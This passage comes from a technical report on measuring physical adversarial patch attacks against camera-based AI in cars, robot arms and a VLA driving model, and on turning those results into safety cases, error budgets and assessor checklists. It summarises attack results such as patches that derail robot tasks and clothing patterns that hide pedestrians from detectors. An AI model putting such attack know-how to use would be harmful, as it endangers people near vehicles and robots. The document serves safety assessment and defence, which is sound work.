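| 5 | 36.2% | 95.7% | 89.9% | 87.0% |

All undisturbed episodes succeeded. After five chunks (two seconds) with the patch, the robot could no longer finish nearly two thirds of the tasks, even with the patch removed. The 36.2% success rate comes from 69 episodes and has a 95% interval of roughly 25 to 49%, clearly below the controls. These controls are better than those in the printed trial, but the patch was digital and fixed in one place in the image, so the rates don't measure the effects of printing or viewpoint.

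Given this result, a safety case's claim about a defence needs to include its speed. A detector that recognises every patch, but only after two seconds, could have a detection rate of 100% and still be too late for most of these tasks. Wu and colleagues also trained an add-on to help the model recover while the patch stayed in view. When the add-on took over after one chunk, the recovery rate rose from 7.7% to 47.4%, and the benefit shrank with longer delays. Developers should therefore test a defence with its real delay, measured from the first disturbed movement to the moment the defence takes control.

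### Task failure and hazard

"Could not finish the task" in these trials means that the robot ran out of steps or did the wrong thing. It doesn't mean that anybody was in danger. Wang, Han and colleagues describe simulated arms that swung off course, failed to grip or ran out of time. An arm that hovers over a table until the clock stops and one that hits a person both count as one failure. The studies in this section measure outcomes at very different distances from harm:

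| Study | What counts as a successful attack | What the count leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Wang, Xie and colleagues, commercial cars | the car does not display the sign in time | whether the driver or car would have stopped |
| Wang and colleagues, simulated stop signs | the car crosses the stop line | whether anyone was in its way |
| Wang and colleagues, simulated pedestrians | the car hits the pedestrian | how severe the impact was |
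| Wang, Han and colleagues, printed patch and arm | the arm does not complete the task | whether it hit or dropped anything |
| Wu and colleagues, patch removed | the arm cannot finish in the remaining steps | whether it moved dangerously |

Only the pedestrian simulations measured physical harm directly. They used an existing T-shirt pattern that hides its wearer from detectors, and a redesigned version of it. With one detector and the existing pattern, the car hit the pedestrian in 0% of runs at 25 mph, 10% at 30 mph and 60% at 35 mph. With the redesigned pattern, the rates were 70%, 80% and 90%. At higher speeds the car has to detect the pedestrian from farther away, so the same pattern becomes more dangerous. The simulation used only camera detections, so a car with lidar or radar might still have braked.

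A test can also miss a hazard if it measures only one kind of failure. Falsely detecting a stop sign can make a car brake hard in moving traffic, but a test that measures only missed signs would not record this. A sign memory may lower the rate of missed signs while raising the rate of false ones, so the developer has to measure both.

Ranking systems by task failure can put them in the wrong order. Here are invented results for two robot arms, each tested 50 times with a patch and with a dummy standing next to the table:

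| Outcome | Arm A | Arm B |
|---|---|---|
| Ran out of time or stopped safely | 33 | 1 |
| Dropped an object or took the wrong one | 9 | 1 |
| Failed after striking the dummy | 2 | 8 |
| **All task failures** | **44 (88%)** | **10 (20%)** |

Arm A has the higher attack success rate, but Arm B strikes the dummy four times as often. The table could omit some strikes, because an arm can hit somebody and then complete its task. Developers should look for hazards in every trial, including those where the arm completes its task and those that would have failed without a patch. If using a dummy is impractical, they can record the arm's speed, the force of any contact and whether the arm entered the space where a person would stand.

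Estimating hazard rates also requires larger samples. Fifty trials were enough to show that a printed patch makes a task fail. But if the arm had struck nothing in all 50, the 95% upper bound on its strike rate would still be 5.8%, or about one strike in 17 attempts.

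## Putting the number into a safety case

Often one team searches for patch attacks, another runs the simulator, and a third tests the real machine. A safety case has to connect their results to a single claim and show which findings would make that claim fail.

### An argument for a delivery robot

This example uses a fictional robot and invented figures. The robot carries parcels around a hospital site and uses one crossing with a pedestrian signal. It reads the signal with a camera and enters the road only after reading green for two seconds. The hazard is that a patch on the signal pole makes it enter on red.

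> When the strongest patch from the developer's search is on the signal pole, release 3.1 of the robot enters the road on red in at most 8% of the approaches in which it would otherwise wait (95% confidence). The patch is at most 20 by 20 cm and stays up for at least a week.

The developer counts the patch that makes the robot misread the signal in the most frames as the strongest. With only one crossing, the attacker cannot look for a worse site, and a patch that stays up for a week cannot target the worst hour of the day. Six subclaims support the top claim:

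| Subclaim | Evidence | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker: a realistic attacker would not find a much stronger patch | full log of the search; two weeks of attempts by an outside team | the outside team makes a patch that works more often |
| Conditions: the tests cover at least 98% of approaches, at their natural frequencies | 2,000 logged crossings | winter logs show 5% of approaches outside the tested range |
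| Simulator: the patch succeeds only in print in at most 5% of approaches | 63 matched approaches, each on a different day | all 63 took place on dry afternoons |
| Estimate: the patch succeeds in at most 0.3% of simulated approaches | 1,764 approaches without a success | the developer had abandoned earlier runs that contained successes |
| System response: the simulated robot decides as the real one does | recorded images replayed through both | the real robot sometimes enters after one second of green |
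| Monitoring: staff notice a patch or a relevant change within a day | unannounced drills with a harmless patch | a drill patch stays up for a week |

Loba and colleagues recommend separating risk arguments, about how the developer reduces a risk, from confidence arguments, about why readers should trust the risk arguments. Here, the three numerical bounds belong in the risk argument, and the outside team's working hours and the dates of the matched approaches belong in the confidence argument.

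The attacker subclaim is the weakest of the six because all the test counts come from one patch. The top claim therefore covers only the strongest patch found in the search. A developer who wanted to drop that restriction would have to rely on the search log and the outside team's failure to find a stronger patch.

### The error budget

Three of the subclaims provide numbers that the developer can add:

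| Source of error | Evidence | Upper bound | Chance that the bound is too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling in simulation | no successes in 1,764 approaches | 0.003 | 0.5% |
| Simulator gap | no successes in print alone in 63 matched approaches | 0.05 | 4% |
| Untested conditions | 24 of 2,000 logged crossings outside the tested range | 0.02 | 0.5% |
| **Total** | | **0.073** | **5%** |

The total is 7.3%, just below the 8% limit. Whenever the real patch succeeds, at least one of three things must be true: the conditions are outside the tested range, the simulated patch also succeeds, or the patch succeeds only in print. The chance that at least one of them is true can't exceed the sum of their separate chances:

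$$P(\text{success}) \le P(\text{simulated success}) + P(\text{success only in print}) + P(\text{untested conditions})$$

This holds whether or not the three events are independent. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) defines the events in its budget so that no two can occur together, which makes the sum exact. An upper bound doesn't need this, because any overlap only makes the total too high. The chances of error in the last column add up in the same way, so the total holds with 95% confidence.

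Adding the bounds is justified only if they all apply to the same patch and use the same unit, so a rate per frame can't be added to a rate per approach. The simulator gap also has to be the share of approaches in which only the printed patch succeeds, not the difference between two average success rates. The budget has to cover every way the patch could succeed. For example, if the simulation leaves out a delay in the real robot's controls, the matched approaches must include it.

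The budget also shows where more testing would help. The table assumes that the extra trials produce no successes either.

| Change | New total |
|---|---|
| Ten times as many simulated approaches | 0.070 |
| Twice as many matched approaches | 0.048 |
| Robot waits for a human operator in all untested conditions | 0.053 |

Even unlimited simulation would leave a total of 0.070, while another 63 matched approaches would cut the total by a third. But the claim could fail if the attack succeeded only in print on even one of those 63, because that would raise the simulator bound to about 0.077 and the total to 0.100.

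Whether 8% is low enough depends on what else could prevent the error from causing an injury. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) works backwards from a tolerable rate of harm. It lists the hazards systematically, uses a fault tree to show how component failures combine to cause each one, and calculates how often each component may fail. If the robot also had a radar that stopped it for approaching vehicles, the same tolerable rate of harm would allow a higher failure rate for the camera, provided the radar worked independently of whatever the patch did to the camera.

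### How far to trust such a number

Dong and colleagues believe that developers can calculate an image classifier's reliability from how it is used and how robust it is. They divide all possible inputs into small cells and average the model's error rates across them, weighting each cell by its share of real inputs, as with the weighted grid of test conditions. They also state their assumptions, so an assessor can check each one.

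Some of these assumptions fail for patches. The method treats all inputs within a cell as equally likely, whereas an attacker looks for the harmful ones. The cells are also very small, with a radius of 0.1 for one set of colour photographs, presumably on the usual scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A patch can turn a black pixel white, which moves the image far outside its original cell. If the logs contain no patched images, its new cell gets almost no weight. A developer can avoid this by holding the patch fixed and weighting the conditions instead, as the robot's developer does.

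Cells without labelled data are another problem, because Dong and colleagues label them by a vote among the model's own predictions. A model that is consistently wrong in such a cell therefore appears to be right. This may explain why their estimates for three artificial datasets are lower than the ordinary test error. The difference is greatest for the sparse dataset, which probably has the most empty cells.

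| Dataset | Test error | Estimated error | Published upper bound | Recalculated upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 1.80% | 0.49% | 0.49% | 0.9% |
| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.83% | 0.83% | 1.6% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.52% | 0.53% | 0.8% |

The published bounds seem too close to the estimates. The formula adds 1.96 standard deviations to each estimate, but the published bounds match adding 1.96 times the reported variance. The last column shows the bounds recalculated using the square root of that variance. Either the published bounds are too low or the column labelled "variance" contains standard deviations. An assessor can find such a discrepancy in a few minutes by recalculating the bounds.

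Other safety engineers don't want to rest the whole argument on a probability, so they make two claims. One is that the failure rate is below a fixed target, with a stated confidence. The other is that the developer has made the remaining risk as low as reasonably practicable, a principle from British safety law. Suppose a cheap metal collar on the signal pole would stop anyone attaching a patch. A developer who left it off could meet the 8% target but couldn't justify the second claim, while one who had tried every affordable measure and still measured a 12% failure rate couldn't justify the first. Tests used to improve the model can support the second claim, but the first needs fresh data.

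Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues (2019), in *Disruptive innovations and disruptive assurance*, examine methods that prove a model's output stays the same for all small changes to a given image. They conclude that such proofs provide little confidence, because the size of the permitted change is arbitrary and nobody can list all future images. An attacker can also make a larger change, such as covering a stop sign. Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues, in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, find it unclear how to extend such results from the selected images to everything a car will see.

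Burton and colleagues also show that an overall error rate can hide a weakness. They covered the lower half of each detected pedestrian in 383 street images. Ten of the network's internal features were active for 80 to 85% of the uncovered pedestrians but only 5 to 25% of the covered ones. These features clearly depend on people's legs. An attacker could exploit that dependence, and a count of missed pedestrians would not reveal it. These objections apply less to direct tests of a printed patch.

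A separate dispute is over how to express confidence in the argument itself. Loba and colleagues mention a proposal to calculate it with subjective logic, a method for combining uncertain opinions. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure of each of the robot's six subclaims. The chance that all six are true is 74% if they are independent, but otherwise it could be anywhere from 70% to 95%. The usual objection is that these inputs are not comparable. "95% confidence" in the simulated rate comes from counting trials, whereas "95% sure that the search was thorough" is an opinion with no record of past accuracy. Multiplying the two gives a result that looks more precise than it is. It seems better to calculate only with the bounds that come from data, and to state the judgement about the attacker in words, next to the finding that would overturn it.

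### Published safety-case patterns

A safety-case pattern is a reusable argument with blanks for the details of a particular system. Salay and colleagues' pattern starts with the probability that a perception error causes a crash and divides this "risk budget" among hazards. For each hazard $i$, the budget has to cover a product of three bounds:

$$\gamma_i \ge \gamma_{\text{scenario}} \cdot \gamma_{\text{error}} \cdot \gamma_{\text{crash}}$$

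A safety case can set limits on how often a dangerous scenario occurs, how often the perception system makes a critical error in it, and how often that error leads to a crash. Suppose one trip in 100 includes a left turn in front of an oncoming car, the system misses that car in one such turn in 1,000, and half of those errors cause a crash. Multiplying these rates gives five crashes per million trips. If a patch raised the error rate to 7.3%, there would be 365 crashes per million trips on which the vehicle encountered a patch.

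They consider natural conditions such as rain, light and reflective paint. They observe that errors caused by rain may be independent from one frame to the next, while a reflective surface keeps causing the same error. A patch behaves like the reflective surface, so a developer who adapts the pattern shouldn't multiply the per-frame error rates together.

Two other parts of the pattern need changing for attacks. Salay and colleagues suggest basing the allowance for overlooked hazards on a list of crash scenarios that covers 99.4% of reported crashes, which leaves 0.6%. But crash records of human drivers can't be used to estimate how often patches will cause crashes. Their formula for sampling error also relies on a normal approximation, which gives an upper bound of zero when a test finds no failures. The developer should use an exact bound instead.

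Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) include attacks in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, which combines the car industry's standard hazard analysis with its threat analysis. One threat they assess is a sticker on a vehicle that makes another car's perception system see an empty road. They rate its impact and resulting risk as high, and its feasibility as medium because the attacker has to get physically close. They recommend treatments including adversarial training. The ratings show that the developer needs to act, but checking whether the training worked would require the attack's success rates before and after training, with new stickers made for the retrained model.

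In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) provide one pattern for arguing that the vehicle rejects dangerous instructions from its user and another for arguing that it carries out safe ones. They apply both to SimLingo, a VLA that drives in the CARLA simulator using only a camera. The argument covers nine situations, including intersections, overtaking and reversing. Yu and colleagues leave adversarial instructions to future work and do not discuss physical attacks.

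A patch could defeat both patterns without changing the instruction. "Overtake the van" is dangerous when a car is coming the other way, but a VLA may classify the instruction as safe if the patch hides that car. SimLingo's safety case also includes the goal that the system processes camera information properly, and an argument about patches would fit there. The evidence for that argument should include trials in which the instruction is dangerous only because of an object that the patch hides.

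### What standards and laws require

A developer might hope to take the 8% limit from a standard. The main documents instead set out processes or general duties:

| Document | What it contains on attacks |
|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), on AI in road vehicles | recommends robustness testing, redundancy and more varied training data |
| ISO 21448, on hazards from the limits of a working system | excludes cybersecurity threats from its scope |
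| UL 4600, on safety cases for autonomous products | names adversarial vulnerabilities and requires a rigorous justification of safety claims |
| ISO/SAE 21434, on vehicle cybersecurity | requires ratings of each attack's impact and feasibility |
| UN Regulation 155, on vehicle cybersecurity | requires a cybersecurity management system and a risk assessment for the vehicle type |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | requires an appropriate level of robustness and, where appropriate, measures against adversarial examples |
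| EU Machinery Regulation, applicable from 20 January 2027 | requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard, where the risks call for it |

Article 15, the Machinery Regulation and UN Regulation 155 set no maximum success rate for attacks. Pavlitska and colleagues compare nine standards and laws and find that eight address robustness, but they list no numerical limit for any of them. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, refers manufacturers to Regulation 155 for protection against cyberattacks. Developers therefore have to justify their own limit, and compliance with these documents doesn't show that 8% is acceptable. UL 4600 contains criteria for judging a safety case but, as Loba and colleagues point out, no procedure for constructing one.

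Pavlitska and colleagues describe automated driving as a high-risk application under the AI Act, but Article 15 does not apply directly to cars that need EU type approval. Instead, under the Act, the European Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules for such vehicles. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postpones the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

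### An assessor's checklist

An assessor who receives a figure such as 7.3% can work through these checks:

- Give two colleagues the claim and ten trial records. If they disagree about which trials count as successes, return the claim to the developer.
- Recalculate every bound from the raw counts, and confirm that the chances of error add up to no more than the claim allows.
- Pick 20 trials at random and trace each one back to its images, conditions and software version.
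- Ask for all abandoned runs and failed searches.
- Repeat the positive control, using an older model and a patch known to defeat it.
- Look at the results for the control patch, including any trials in which it caused the failure.
- Pay an outside team to attack the system for a fixed time with the access that the claim describes.
- Compare the dates, weather and positions of the matched trials with the deployment logs.
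- Recalculate the rate with a mix of conditions that the developer did not choose.
- Watch recordings of trials in which the attack "failed", and look for other hazards such as sudden braking.
- Check that the software, camera and site in the claim are the ones in use today.

The outside attack is probably the most expensive item, but it is the only one that can reveal a stronger patch.

### When the number expires

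The 7.3% describes one release of the software, with one camera, at one crossing. Four kinds of event make it invalid:

| Event | What becomes invalid | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | patch search, simulated rate, matched trials | optimise new patches for the new model and repeat both tests |
| New camera | the same results, and the renderer's camera settings | recalibrate the renderer, then proceed as after retraining |
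| New attack method | the attacker subclaim | run the new method, and repeat both tests if it finds a stronger patch |
| New site | the logs and every rate that depends on them | collect new logs, model the new crossing and run new matched trials there |

Salay and colleagues designed their pattern so that a change of model affects only the claims about its error rates on individual frames. Claims about attacks require more rework, because the strongest patch for the old model may not be the strongest for the new one. Trying the old patches on a new release is still a useful quick check. If any of them pushes the rate above 8%, the claim is false, but if they all fail, the developer still has to search for new patches.

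Some changes happen without the developer's knowledge. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that suppliers may update AI models without notice, so the system in use may no longer be the one in the safety case. Before each crossing, the robot can compare its software and camera identifiers with those in the safety case and wait for a human operator if they differ.

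A new attack method doesn't change any identifier, so somebody has to follow the research and decide when a publication warrants a new search. The safety case should name that person, set a deadline for the search and state what the robot does in the meantime.

Keeping the number valid also limits how often the developer can retrain. The 63 matched approaches take at least nine weeks because each is run on a different day. A developer who released a new model every month would never have a valid number for the one in service. Running several approaches a day would save less time than expected, because approaches on the same day would not be independent. The developer could instead leave the part of the software that reads the signal unchanged, update the rest, and rerun the system-response checks for each release.
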